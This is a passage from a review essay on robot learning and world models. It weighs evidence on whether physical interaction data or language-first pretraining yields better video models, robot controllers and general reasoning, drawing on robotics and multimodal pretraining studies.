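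*Apple-$\pi$* (2026) adds that video models have particular trouble when the physical law governing a motion changes partway through. For example, when a ball rolls off a table, falls and hits a block, its speed at the end of each stage has to be its starting speed in the next. Models also did worse with real scenes than with simulated ones, though the same laws applied in both.

### Adding the action

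None of these physics tests lets anyone act on the scene, for example by pushing the glass. A model needs information about actions before it can respond to one, so adding actions to video clearly helps in that respect. The amount required may be small. V-JEPA 2 was trained on less than one hour of robot recordings for every 16,000 hours of other video. Jang writes that DreamZero, a world-action model he worked on, adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recorded play. In another experiment, adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or a different robot, with no record of the movements, led to a relative improvement of more than 42% in its results. But he also writes that on new tasks, such as untying a shoelace, the robot tries roughly the right movement but doesn't carry it out accurately or reliably.

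Learning from actions is not the same as learning what they cause. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SWAM*, present a world-action model that begins as a video generator. In the notation of the first section, where $H$ is the history, $G$ the task, $A$ the action and $S$ what the sensors register afterwards, it divides the problem like this:

$$P(A,S\mid H,G)=P(S\mid H,G)\times P(A\mid H,G,S)$$

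The first factor predicts how the scene will look as the robot does the task, and the second works out which movements fit that video. This reverses the division in the first section, which predicted the result of a given action. Mathematically, both versions describe the same probabilities, but in SWAM information passes only from the video part to the action part, so a user can't enter an action, such as a push from the left, and see its predicted result. SWAM may still control a robot well, because predicting a successful outcome and then finding the movements for it is a sensible approach.

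So the results for such models concern control more than prediction. In simulation, SWAM completed 88% of tasks in familiar scenes and 62% when the scenes changed. On real robots facing unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, it completed 40%, compared with 23% for the best competitor. Zhou and colleagues also warn that training on actions can damage the links a video generator has already learned between words and events. More physical data can therefore make a model worse in some respects, unless developers also keep training it on ordinary video.

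The second version of StrucPhysVideo takes commands as input and predicts what the camera will show. Across 5,000 clips, it followed the real gripper's path better than a rival model, DreamDojo, scoring 0.83 out of 1 to DreamDojo's 0.79. But its builders had to strengthen its response to commands artificially. They sometimes blanked out the commands during training, so the model learned to predict with and without them. They then doubled the difference between the two predictions and trained the final model on the result, which raised the path score from 0.79 to 0.83. Without this step, the model apparently relied too much on what robots usually do next, even though it had trained on the correct commands.

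The clips also came from another release of the dataset used in training, and each shows only what happened after the movement the operator chose. To test a changed action properly, researchers would need to set up the same scene several times, push the glass differently each time and compare the predictions. The StrucPhysVideo team also didn't report comparing identical video models trained with and without the recorded movements, so we can't tell from its results whether actions improve prediction more generally. The team gave no Physics-IQ score for the version that follows commands.

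### Watching, mostly

The training data for these models contains far less interaction than the phrase "physical AI" suggests. The collection that Zhou and colleagues assembled is unusually rich in recorded movements, and it still breaks down like this:

| Source | Hours | Records movements? |
|---|---|---|
| General video | 11,000 | No |
| Video from head cameras and similar | 11,000 | No |
| People using handheld grippers | 15,000 | Yes |
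| Robots | 10,000 | Yes |

Even the data in the last two rows mostly records movements that somebody else chose, so it can mislead a model just as the records of drivers on icy roads can.

Some developers try to recover the missing actions from video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how Google's Genie does this. One part of the model learns a code for the change between frames, called a latent action, and another part learns to predict the next scene from that code. A user can then control what happens next by choosing a code. The codes have consistent effects but need not match any physical movement. A code also represents a change regardless of its cause, so if a glass falls because a lorry shook the table, the model may give that event the same code as a person knocking the glass over.

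Jang proposes to use language instead, by captioning 100 million hours of head-camera video with phrases like "grasping the handle", so that the words stand in for the action. If this works, it would support training on physical data, but not the idea that physical data should come before language.

### No common test

No single test appears to have covered text-first models, video models and models trained on actions. IntPhys and IntPhys 2 come closest because both have been used to test language-based models and the JEPA family, but neither includes actions. The two realistic physics tests cover only video generators, and robot trials compare robot controllers only with each other. It therefore remains unproven that physical data produces more reliable world models than text-first training does at a similar model size and cost. V-JEPA's result on the first IntPhys is the best evidence that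 it does, but the IntPhys 2 results weaken that evidence considerably.

A fair test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show each model a glass on a table, specify a push, and prepare two pictures of possible outcomes. A language model that accepts images could choose one, a video generator could produce its own outcome to compare with the pictures, and a JEPA model could select the picture closer to its prediction. The researchers would then repeat the test with a different push.

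Even so, the winner might not settle the argument, because the leading video models already contain a lot of language. StrucPhysVideo uses a frozen vision-language model of 32 billion parameters to process its captions and first frames. When its builders kept the same videos but replaced ordinary captions with ones that described contact, materials and changes of state, its Physics-IQ Verified score rose from 43.9% to 45.5%. Wan 2.2's smaller model gained 2.2 points from the same change.

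## Do robots learn better with or without a start in language?

Robot controllers allow a more direct test of the text-first route than video models do. Researchers can build the same controller twice, once from a model that has already learned from text and images and once from random parameters. They then train both on the same robot recordings and count how often each completes a task. When recordings are scarce, the controller that starts from text and images succeeds far more often. But the robotics company Generalist has built capable controllers almost entirely without that start, using far more physical interaction data than the academic experiments used.

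### Teaching a language model to move

A VLM produces words, so the first VLAs turned movements into word-like tokens. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's RT-2, from 2023, as an early example. Suppose a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right in one step. A developer divides that range into 200 slots, each a millimetre wide, and gives each slot its own token. Moving three centimetres to the right becomes token 130. The model learns to predict token 130 after an image and an instruction, just as it learned to predict "fell" after "She let go of the glass and it".

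Most newer controllers have a separate action module that outputs movements as ordinary numbers. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with outputting movements as tokens, using the same VLM, and numbers nearly always worked better. On simulated tasks with one type of robot arm, the controller succeeded 65% of the time with numbers and 36% with tokens.

π0.7, Physical Intelligence's controller, uses both. The part that came from Gemma3 learns to predict movement tokens. A module with 860 million parameters produces the actual movement, starting from random noise and refining it in small steps, much as a video generator produces a video. This module can read Gemma3's activations, but the training procedure doesn't let the module's errors change Gemma3's parameters. This protects what Gemma3 has already learned from a module that starts out knowing nothing.

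Ai and colleagues also rely heavily on language and pictures in the instructions. A training recording can come with a description of the whole task, a description of the current step ("open the fridge door"), its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. It can also include a picture of how the scene should look when the step ends. These labels let the controller learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because a user can later ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. When the robot is in use, a second model draws the picture of the desired scene. That model began as an image generator with 14 billion parameters, so π0.7 benefits from internet data through both models.

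Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a robot that never folded laundry in the training data. It did about as well as expert operators on their first try at folding a shirt with that robot by remote control. This is an achievement, though a person's first attempts with an unfamiliar robot are not a very high standard. π0.7 could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task, while a person talked it through the steps. The researchers can then use those instructions to train a version that instructs itself and does the task alone.

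An obvious advantage of starting with language is that people can teach a robot by talking to it. But these results don't show how much of π0.7's skill with shirts and sweet potatoes came from Gemma3. Measuring that requires a comparison with a controller without that pretraining.

### Taking the pretraining away

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, made this comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B, an open VLM with about four billion parameters. They trained one controller starting from the VLM and another from random parameters, then tested both on three sets of simulated tasks. Libero-10 has long tasks for a single arm. SimplerBridge uses training recordings from a real arm but tests the controller in a simulator. RoboCasa has a humanoid robot with two arms, and each movement consists of 29 numbers. They also tried both a simple action module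 and a larger one that refines random noise. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Tasks | Simple module, random start | Simple module, VLM start | Larger module, random start | Larger module, VLM start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-10 | 66.6 | 92.4 | 68.6 | 91.8 |
| SimplerBridge | 19.4 | 45.8 | 28.9 | 50.5 |
| RoboCasa | 20.3 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 51.7 |

Starting from a VLM added between 22 and 29 percentage points. The larger module reduced this advantage, most noticeably on RoboCasa, so a better way of producing movements can make up for some of the missing pretraining. The controllers received only one camera image and an instruction. Lin and colleagues left out the positions of the robot's joints to make differences between VLMs easier to see. A controller that also received those positions might depend less on the VLM.

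Other groups have found similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested three VLMs and found that starting from random parameters instead reduced success on SimplerBridge from around 50% to between 14% and 18%. They also used a simulator called Calvin, in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. The robot completed an average of 3.5 to 4.1 tasks with a VLM start and 1.1 to 1.8 without one. Ye and colleagues trained a single controller on recordings from several simulators and robots, but this data did not make up for the missing pretraining. Success on RoboCasa was 57.3% when the controller started from Qwen3-VL and 28.8% when it started from random parameters.

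This is what we would expect if pretraining does for a robot part of what evolution did for a baby. But these VLMs all learned from images as well as text, and starting from random weights removes the benefit of both. The experiments show that pretraining on text and images is much better than no pretraining, but they don't show that language is the useful part. An encoder like V-JEPA 2's, which learned from video without captions, might provide much of the same benefit.

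### What the robot gets from the VLM

The VLM's parameters are a good starting point for learning, but they don't seem to contain ready-made knowledge of how to move an arm. Lin and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL's parameters and trained only the action module. With the simple module, the robot succeeded at most 1% of the time. With the larger module, it reached 44% on Libero-10 and about 15% on the other two sets of tasks, well below the controllers that began with random parameters and could adjust all of them.

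A VLM trained to control a robot particularly needs to adapt its vision. Its image encoder turns a picture into activations that the language part can use. When Zhang and colleagues froze only this encoder during robot training, success on SimplerBridge dropped from 47% to 26% for one VLM and from 55% to 13% for another. Freezing the numbers that represent individual words made little difference.

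Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck and language matters less. But the comparison is rather lopsided, because the large language network between the encoder and the action module could still change in every case. The results show that features suited to answering questions about pictures aren't good enough for controlling a gripper, but they don't establish that a robot gains little from language pretraining.

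Physical interaction data can improve these features. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B extra training in predicting a real robot arm's movements from camera images. They then built a controller from it, keeping the image encoder frozen. Success rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when the extra training had updated the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it hadn't.

The timing mattered much less. When the encoder could still change while the controller learned its tasks, success was 56.3% without the extra training and 59.4% with it. So the encoder needed to learn from physical data at some point, but learning from it late still gave most of the benefit. This is a small but fairly direct piece of evidence against the idea that physical experience must come first.

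Zhang and colleagues compared nine VLMs and found that those that understood pictures better made better robot controllers on Calvin, but not on SimplerBridge or Libero-10. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerBridge. Ye and colleagues found that stronger VLMs generally produced better controllers, with success on RoboCasa rising from 39% for the older Florence-2 to 54% for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. These findings are compatible, because newer VLMs can be better starting points on the whole even if scores on questions about pictures are a poor guide to choosing between two particular models.

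Teaching a VLM to answer questions about robots doesn't reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM on questions made from real robot recordings. It improved by 60% on questions of that kind, but the controller they built from it did slightly worse on Calvin than one built from the original VLM. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on questions about the order and causes of events in videos, which raised success on Libero-10 by 4.0 points but lowered it on SimplerBridge by 7.6. This fits the earlier evidence from ratings of sensory words, where training on one kind of question barely improved answers to another.

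### Adding movement without wiping out the rest

One argument for putting physical experience first is that physical data added late might give the model a few skills without changing what it has already learned. These experiments point to the opposite danger, that late training changes too much.

Lin and colleagues compared two ways of continuing a VLM's training before it learned to control a robot. They either adjusted all its parameters or used LoRA, which mostly leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Both versions learned to answer questions about where things are in a picture. The fully retrained VLM answered them better but controlled robots less well, with an average success rate of 68.8% on Libero-10 and RoboCasa, compared with 71.4% for the original VLM and 73.2% for the LoRA version. Full retraining also damaged the VLM's general abilities.

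LoRA's changes can also be too strong. Lin and colleagues scaled them by different amounts before building the controller. Success on Libero-10 was 92.4% without the changes, 94.6% at half strength, 95.6% at full strength and 92.7% at double strength.

Training on robot data can do similar damage. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 232,600 recordings from many kinds of robots before training it on RoboCasa, and success fell from 53.8% to 27.8%. Their best controller for real robots skipped this extra stage. It succeeded 34% of the time on eleven tasks with a real arm, against 13% for π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7 that had learned from a wide range of robot data. Lin and colleagues instead used recordings from two-armed robots, which resemble the RoboCasa humanoid more closely. Success rose from 49.5% to 52.0% when they updated all the parameters and to 54.0% with LoRA. Whether more physical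 data helps seems to depend on which robot it comes from and how the model learns from it.

Lin and colleagues also tested the order of training. They trained the VLM to answer questions about the locations of objects and about scenes from the robot's own point of view, either before training it on robot recordings or at the same time. Success on RoboCasa was 55.2% when the questions came first, 52.6% when the two were mixed, and 54.0% without the questions. They suggest that the two kinds of training compete for the limited number of parameters in LoRA. When they trained all the parameters instead, mixing a broader set of questions with the recordings gave 53.2%, compared with 52.0% for the recordings alone.

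These differences are small. Lin and colleagues tested each controller in 3,600 simulated attempts, so chance could easily produce a difference of one or two points, and another training run might give different results. More importantly, every sequence started with a VLM, so none of them puts movement before language. *APT*, mentioned in the first section, comes closer, but it puts movement before instructions in only one part of the controller. A proper test would train the whole network on robot recordings first, then add large amounts of text and images, and compare it with a network that received the same data in the opposite order.

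### Half a million hours without a VLM

Generalist does start with physical data, and on a much larger scale. Although the company says its staff helped invent VLAs, Generalist AI (2026) calls vision-language training a "helpful crutch" for roboticists who don't have enough data of their own. It also claims there is growing evidence that training from scratch "always wins" when data and compute are sufficient.

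The company's first evidence came from GEN-0, in November 2025. Generalist trained it on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling things in homes, warehouses and workplaces. It trained versions on different amounts of this data, gave each the same further training on a group of tasks, and measured their errors in predicting the next movement. The errors followed a scaling law:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

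Here $L$ is the error on the task, $D$ is the number of recordings used in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that Generalist fitted to its results. The formula gives an error of 1 when $D$ equals $D_c$, and a larger $\alpha$ means the error falls faster as $D$ increases.

Generalist gives the formula without values for the constants, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose $D_c$ is 1,000 recordings and $\alpha$ is 0.1. With a million recordings, the error is

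$$\left(\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{0.1}\approx 0.50$$

The error falls to 0.40 with ten million recordings and to 0.25 with a billion. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by about 21%, so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. A company can use a law like this to predict whether collecting more recordings will help, but the law can also imply that large improvements will be very expensive.

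The formula must eventually break down, too, because it predicts that the error will approach zero, and no amount of data will let a model predict perfectly whether a person will pick up a glass with the left hand or the right. Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of skill, since a robot that chooses the other hand hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Generalist therefore tested real robots as well, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often.

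Model size mattered as well. GEN-0 models with one billion parameters stopped improving early as they received more data, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve. Researchers call this stalling "ossification", and according to Generalist they had previously seen it in language models of only about ten million parameters. Generalist connects the difference with Moravec's paradox, since it might mean that physical skill needs a bigger network than language does. But the two kinds of model differ so much in data and training that their sizes aren't directly comparable. Still, if a test of the robot-first route fails with a small model, the model's size may be the reason.

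By April 2026 the company had over 500,000 hours of data and a new model, GEN-1, with about 99% of its parameters trained from scratch. Generalist AI says the pretraining data came from people wearing inexpensive recording devices, and not from robots at all. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task, during which it had to learn both the task and how to control that robot. The company compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

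| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results are good evidence that pretraining on physical data can be very useful for physical tasks. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret. With the invented value of $\alpha$ above, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would reduce the prediction error by only 6%. GEN-1 also had better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and the company credits all of them for the improvement.

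### Learning a task from one demonstration

Generalist AI's most surprising result came in August 2026, when *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that can do in-context learning, the ability that made GPT-3 famous. A person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, such as opening a zipper or taking money out of a wallet, usually with a pair of handheld grippers. An operator puts the recording into GEN-1.5's 30-second memory, and the robot tries to repeat the task without any change to the model's parameters. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks.

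Generalist AI also reports 83% success for GEN-1.5 with "few-shot" learning, which here means adjusting the model's parameters in ten training steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations). In GPT-3, the term meant putting several examples in the input, without changing the parameters. Ten steps on five minutes of data is still very little training for a robot, and it changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%.

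Generalist says it never trained GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from demonstrations. The company doesn't know why the ability appeared, but suggests that physical work may be repetitive enough for a model to learn to detect and continue patterns. If that is right, in-context learning doesn't require pretraining on large amounts of text. That would support the robot-first argument, because at least one of the general abilities that made language models so useful could also come from physical data.

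It's hard to know how new the tasks were to the model. Generalist didn't deliberately add them to the pretraining data, but didn't choose them to differ from it either, and half a million hours of household and factory work probably include many tasks involving zippers. The company itself compares the learning to reminding the model of something it almost knows.

In Generalist's best example of newer behaviour, people gave five minutes of demonstrations, using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When the robot received a banana, it swept with the banana. When it received a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. Copying the demonstrated movements wouldn't have produced this behaviour, but the search could have missed a similar scene, and a few successful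 videos don't show how often the robot improvises well.

All these results come from the company that sells the models, and other researchers can't check them without its data. GEN-1.5 isn't free of language either, since it takes text as input, and GEN-0's further training included written instructions. Most of the "experience" was also human, and a model can learn to imitate people's movements without learning why they made them.

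The results also don't cover most of what people mean by general AI. Generalist's tests use boxes, phones, jars and blocks, and include no algebra, essays or reasoning about anything absent from the scene. They therefore don't test Generalist's belief that physical experience will finally let a machine make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia.

### How long does a head start last?

The academic experiments and Generalist's results seem to conflict, partly because "training from scratch" has two meanings. Both groups started with random parameters, but Lin and colleagues trained directly on recordings of the tasks, while Generalist first did an enormous amount of physical pretraining. The academic controllers without a VLM are most like Generalist's controllers with no pretraining, which succeeded only 19% of the time on average. Both groups found that a controller with no pretraining does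 badly, but they disagree about what the pretraining should contain.

RoboCasa also provides far less data than GEN-1's pretraining used. Even if each of its roughly 24,000 recordings lasted a full minute, they would total 400 hours, less than a thousandth of GEN-1's pretraining data. With only those 400 hours, a robot may benefit from a VLM because it doesn't have to learn from scratch what a cup looks like, but after half a million hours of watching hands pick things up, it may have little left to gain from the VLM.

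Suppose a VLM start is worth an extra 10,000 hours of physical data, and again let $\alpha$ be 0.1 in the scaling law. For a developer with 100 hours of recordings, it's like having 10,100, which reduces the error by 37%. For a developer with 500,000 hours, it's like having 510,000, which reduces the error by 0.2%.

These numbers are invented, but researchers can measure a head start this way. Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2021) did so for language models learning to write code. When code was scarce, pretraining on ordinary text helped as much as a lot of extra code would have. When code was plentiful, some of the smaller models did worse with that pretraining than without it.

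A robotics result hints at the same pattern. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL extra pretraining on 630,000 recordings that partly matched RoboTwin, another set of simulated tasks. This improved success by 13 points when they had few recordings of the tasks themselves, but by less than half a point when they had many. That head start came from robot data, though, and one from language may not fade in the same way. Physical recordings are unlikely to teach a robot what "the cup my grandmother gave me" means, even if they might eventually teach it what cups look like.

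Existing results don't settle how much a VLM start helps when physical data is abundant. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Generalist, which timed robots folding identical boxes. GEN-0 and π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence controller built on a VLM, both took about 34 seconds, while GEN-1 took 12. The similar times for GEN-0 and π0 give no sign that either start is better, and GEN-1 differs from π0 in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the start.

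A better experiment would train the same network on the same physical data from four starts: random parameters, a language model, an encoder trained only on video, and a VLM. It would repeat this with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 hours of recordings, then test all the controllers on unfamiliar tasks. If the advantage of the VLM start disappeared as the data increased, Generalist would be right to call it a crutch. If the video start did just as well as the VLM start at every amount of data, the benefit in the academic experiments probably came more from images than from language. Generalist has enough data to run this experiment, but the academic groups don't.

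## Does physical training improve language and general reasoning?

Training first on text and images helps a robot when physical recordings are scarce. The robot-first argument also requires that learning from physical tasks, such as handling glasses, improve how well a model later reads, plans and reasons. Researchers could test this directly by training one model on a robot's sensor readings and movements and then on text, training a second model on the same text alone, and giving both the same reasoning exams. Groups at Meta, Google DeepMind and several universities have run experiments that share part of this design, but in none of them did researchers train a model on physical data first, add language second and then measure general reasoning.

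### Words and pictures from the start

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch on text, video, captioned images and recordings of robots moving around. Starting without an already trained language model makes it easier to tell what the pictures contributed. In the main comparison, one model trained on 520 billion tokens of text, while others trained on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other material. All of them were then tested on predicting text that was not in their training data.

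The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, where $w_i$ is the token in position $i$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in 15 would have a perplexity of 15, as if it were guessing among 15 equally likely tokens each time.

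Adding plain video gave a slightly lower perplexity on web text than text alone, and adding captioned images gave the highest. A mixture of everything, including the robots' movements, was slightly worse than text alone. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions did the harm because their wording differs from ordinary prose, and they found that the captions least like web text did the most harm. The images themselves seem to do almost no harm to language performance. But the text-only model also had half as much training, and a fairer comparison might have trained it on another 520 billion tokens of text. No mixture added only robot movements to the text, so the comparison can't show what the movements contributed.

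Training on text helps models with images much more than training on images helps them with language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a team led from Meta held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Scores for visual understanding rose steadily as the amount of text increased. The test questions are written in words, so some of the improvement may come from better reading. But the models also got better at generating images without any written prompt, which better reading can't explain. When the team reversed the experiment, adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text lowered language scores slightly. Also training the model to generate images made no consistent difference to its language scores.

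The team also tried different mixtures with a fixed total of one trillion tokens. The language score here is an average over 11 tests of reading, general knowledge and common sense:

| Text | Describing images | Generating images | Language score | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 46.6 | 37.0 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 47.0 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 48.1 | 35.8 |

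Raising the share of text in the training data from 10% to 70% cuts the image data by two thirds, yet visual understanding scores rise by more than five points. Language scores are highest when the training data contains hardly any images.

General data also helped a model plan a robot's routes. Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict a moving robot's next view from four camera frames and the next movement written as text, then used its predictions to plan routes. Training on 50 billion tokens of these recordings plus 50 billion tokens of ordinary video produced better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of the recordings alone. Adding plain text instead of video also helped. In another test, with 200 billion tokens in total, performance levelled off once robot recordings made up 1% of the data. This is encouraging for developers who want to add physical data late and in small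 amounts.

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the robot-first argument is that training on plain coloured squares improved a model's language, while training on photographs made it worse. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* paired 50 billion tokens of text with 50 billion tokens of images, and varied only the images. Compared with text alone, squares of a single solid colour lowered perplexity on text (lower is better) by 0.21, and images of random noise lowered it by 0.18. Video raised it by 0.05 and photographs by 0.08. If pictures improved language by supplying knowledge of the world, photographs should have helped most and plain squares not at all.

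The team's explanation is that two effects compete. Learning a second kind of data helps the network somewhat in general, but realistic images also use up parameters that text needs. A much larger network might have room for both, and the team acknowledges that new kinds of transfer could appear at that scale. The benefit also depended on which parameters text and images shared. Attention layers let a network use other tokens in its input while it processes one of them. When text and images shared these layers but had separate copies of the layers that process each token by itself, both improved. Both got worse when they shared all parameters, and neither changed when they shared none.

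### When should the pictures arrive?

The same study tested whether a developer could finish language training first, since images seemed to do so little for language. Each model trained on one trillion tokens in total, with images added after 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of text. Language improved a little with a longer text-only phase and then levelled off, while most visual scores fell steeply. Some of that fall is expected, because the models that started on images later also saw fewer of them. The model that began with 800 billion tokens of text had 100 billion tokens of images, while the one that trained on both from the start had 500 billion.

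A larger comparison removed this problem. Two models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens and received the same number of image tokens, but the first received them throughout training and the second only in the last 40%. The first scored 52.9% on language and 41.4% on visual understanding, and the second scored 51.8% and 40.7%. Early images may therefore help language a little. But the second model's images were packed more densely, which may have crowded out text near the end of training. The comparison also used a single random seed, so it's hard to know how much of a one-point gap is due to chance.

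The study then tested an idea much closer to the robot-first claim. People see before they speak, so a model might do better if it learned from images first. The researchers split the training into stages for language, describing images and generating images, and tried all six orders. None matched learning everything together on the visual tasks, and starting with vision did not consistently beat joint training. Repeating some of the earlier data in later stages helped only slightly.

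This experiment is weak evidence about the order of training, because a model can forget what it learned first. A model that trained on images and then on 500 billion tokens of text could have learned something useful from the images and lost most of it by the end. The experiment does count against a strict schedule in which one kind of training stops before the next begins.

One experiment is relevant to the worry that a model already good with text will learn little from physical data added later. Researchers took five models that had trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text, and trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens of text and images. The layers that process images started from random parameters in each model. The more text a model had trained on beforehand, the weaker the activity in those layers became and the less attention the model gave to the image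 when describing it, an effect the researchers call "vision laziness".

This supports that worry, since every run used the same amount of image data. But the experiment measured how much the models used their images and did not test whether they reasoned worse. It also supports mixing images and text from the beginning as the remedy, which is different from putting images or robots first.

### Playing games after learning language

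It's easier to add physical experience to a finished language model, and Google did so early. Danny Driess and colleagues (2023) built PaLM-E by feeding images and robot data into PaLM, a large language model, and training the combined system on a mixture that was about 9% robot tasks. Training on the whole mixture more than doubled success on robot planning tasks, compared with training on the robot tasks alone, but it mostly harmed language performance. On language tests that require writing an answer, the smallest version lost 87% of the original model's performance, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost only 4%. A bigger network can evidently learn robot tasks and keep most of its language ability, but these results don't show that the training improves writing or reasoning.

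*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a model that gets more active experience by playing three-dimensional video games. The model receives images of the screen and returns keystrokes and mouse movements. Google DeepMind started with a small version of Gemini, trained it to imitate recordings of human players, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Without this training, the same version of Gemini completed 3.2% of the tasks in these games and a larger version completed 7.0%, so pretraining on text and images had not taught either to play. SIMA 2's success rate was close to that of experienced players with the same time limits.

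The SIMA Team then gave SIMA 2 three exams that have nothing to do with games. The table gives the change in its score as a percentage of the original model's score:

| Exam | After imitating players | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had scored 60% in mathematics, the version that imitated players would have scored about 45%, and the final one about 51%. The SIMA Team calls this a "minor regression", which seems to understate the decline in mathematics and science. Performance fell even though the developers mixed some of Gemini's original kind of training data with the game data to protect its other abilities. The team also cites earlier work in which training on actions alone left a model unable to hold a conversation.

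Any specialised training of a small model might have lowered its scores as much, so these results don't show that games are particularly bad for reasoning. The AIME figures are also noisy, since each exam has only 15 questions. But nothing in the table suggests that acting in a three-dimensional world made the model a better general reasoner.

Comparing SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, gives stronger evidence for starting with language. SIMA 1 had a pretrained vision system but learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. Neither system trained on Minecraft, yet SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 managed two. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game training was entirely in English. The two systems differ in other ways, so language may not explain the whole gap.

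Training on games can improve a model's reasoning under some conditions. In *Play to Generalize*, Yunfei Xie and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter VLM on simple games such as Snake. Its scores on mathematics problems with pictures rose, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing a move, so the practice may have improved its reasoning in words as much as its grasp of space. Snake is also played on a flat grid with only four directions of movement, so it has very little in common with handling physical objects.

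### Patterns before words

The best evidence that language models benefit from learning something else before text comes from cellular automaton data, which has no physical content. A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that change state step by step according to the states of their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on this kind of data before giving them any text.

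Their grids have 12 rows and 12 columns, and each cell is in one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random parameters determines each cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Every training sequence uses a new random network and so follows a different rule. The researchers run the rule for many steps and then compress the result with gzip, a file compression program. If the result shrinks to less than half its size, they discard it as too repetitive.

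To make the grids readable by a language model, the researchers cut each one into 36 blocks of four cells. A block can take 10,000 forms, and each form gets its own token. Two markers show where each grid starts and ends, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 53 steps. The model learns to predict the next token, as it would with text. To do this well, it has to work out the hidden rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the next one.

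After training the models on 164 million tokens of automata, the researchers reset the layers that translate tokens into and out of the network, since those tokens mean nothing in English. They kept the other layers and began ordinary pretraining on text, mathematics or code. In the main comparisons, models with up to three billion parameters ended with a perplexity 4% to 6% lower than models that had started from random parameters. For one model with 400 million parameters, the reduction was 8.6%. The models trained on automata also learned 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. At 1.6 times, a model needs about 63% as many tokens to reach the same perplexity, including the automata tokens.

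Training on automata had a surprisingly large benefit for so little data. The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times the amount of automata data. The automata also worked better than a preliminary stage of training on 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

The effect on reasoning was less impressive. The share of school mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The model did not improve significantly at writing code.

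Lee and colleagues think that automata help because memorising them is useless. A model can predict much of a text by learning which words tend to appear together, but each automaton sequence follows a new rule that the model must work out from the context. Resetting the attention layers after the automata stage removed more of the benefit than resetting any other part. Attention units that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern are important for in-context learning, and the trained networks had 22 times as many of them as random networks.

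Training on even simpler patterns can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on the output of short algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or balancing nested brackets. In one test, pretraining very small networks on nested brackets raised their accuracy at finding an item in a list of 30 pairs from 10% to 98%. In larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, a first stage of this training using 0.1% to 0.3% of the data was enough to improve ordinary pretraining. Models that began this way could reach the same error with 55% of the usual text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

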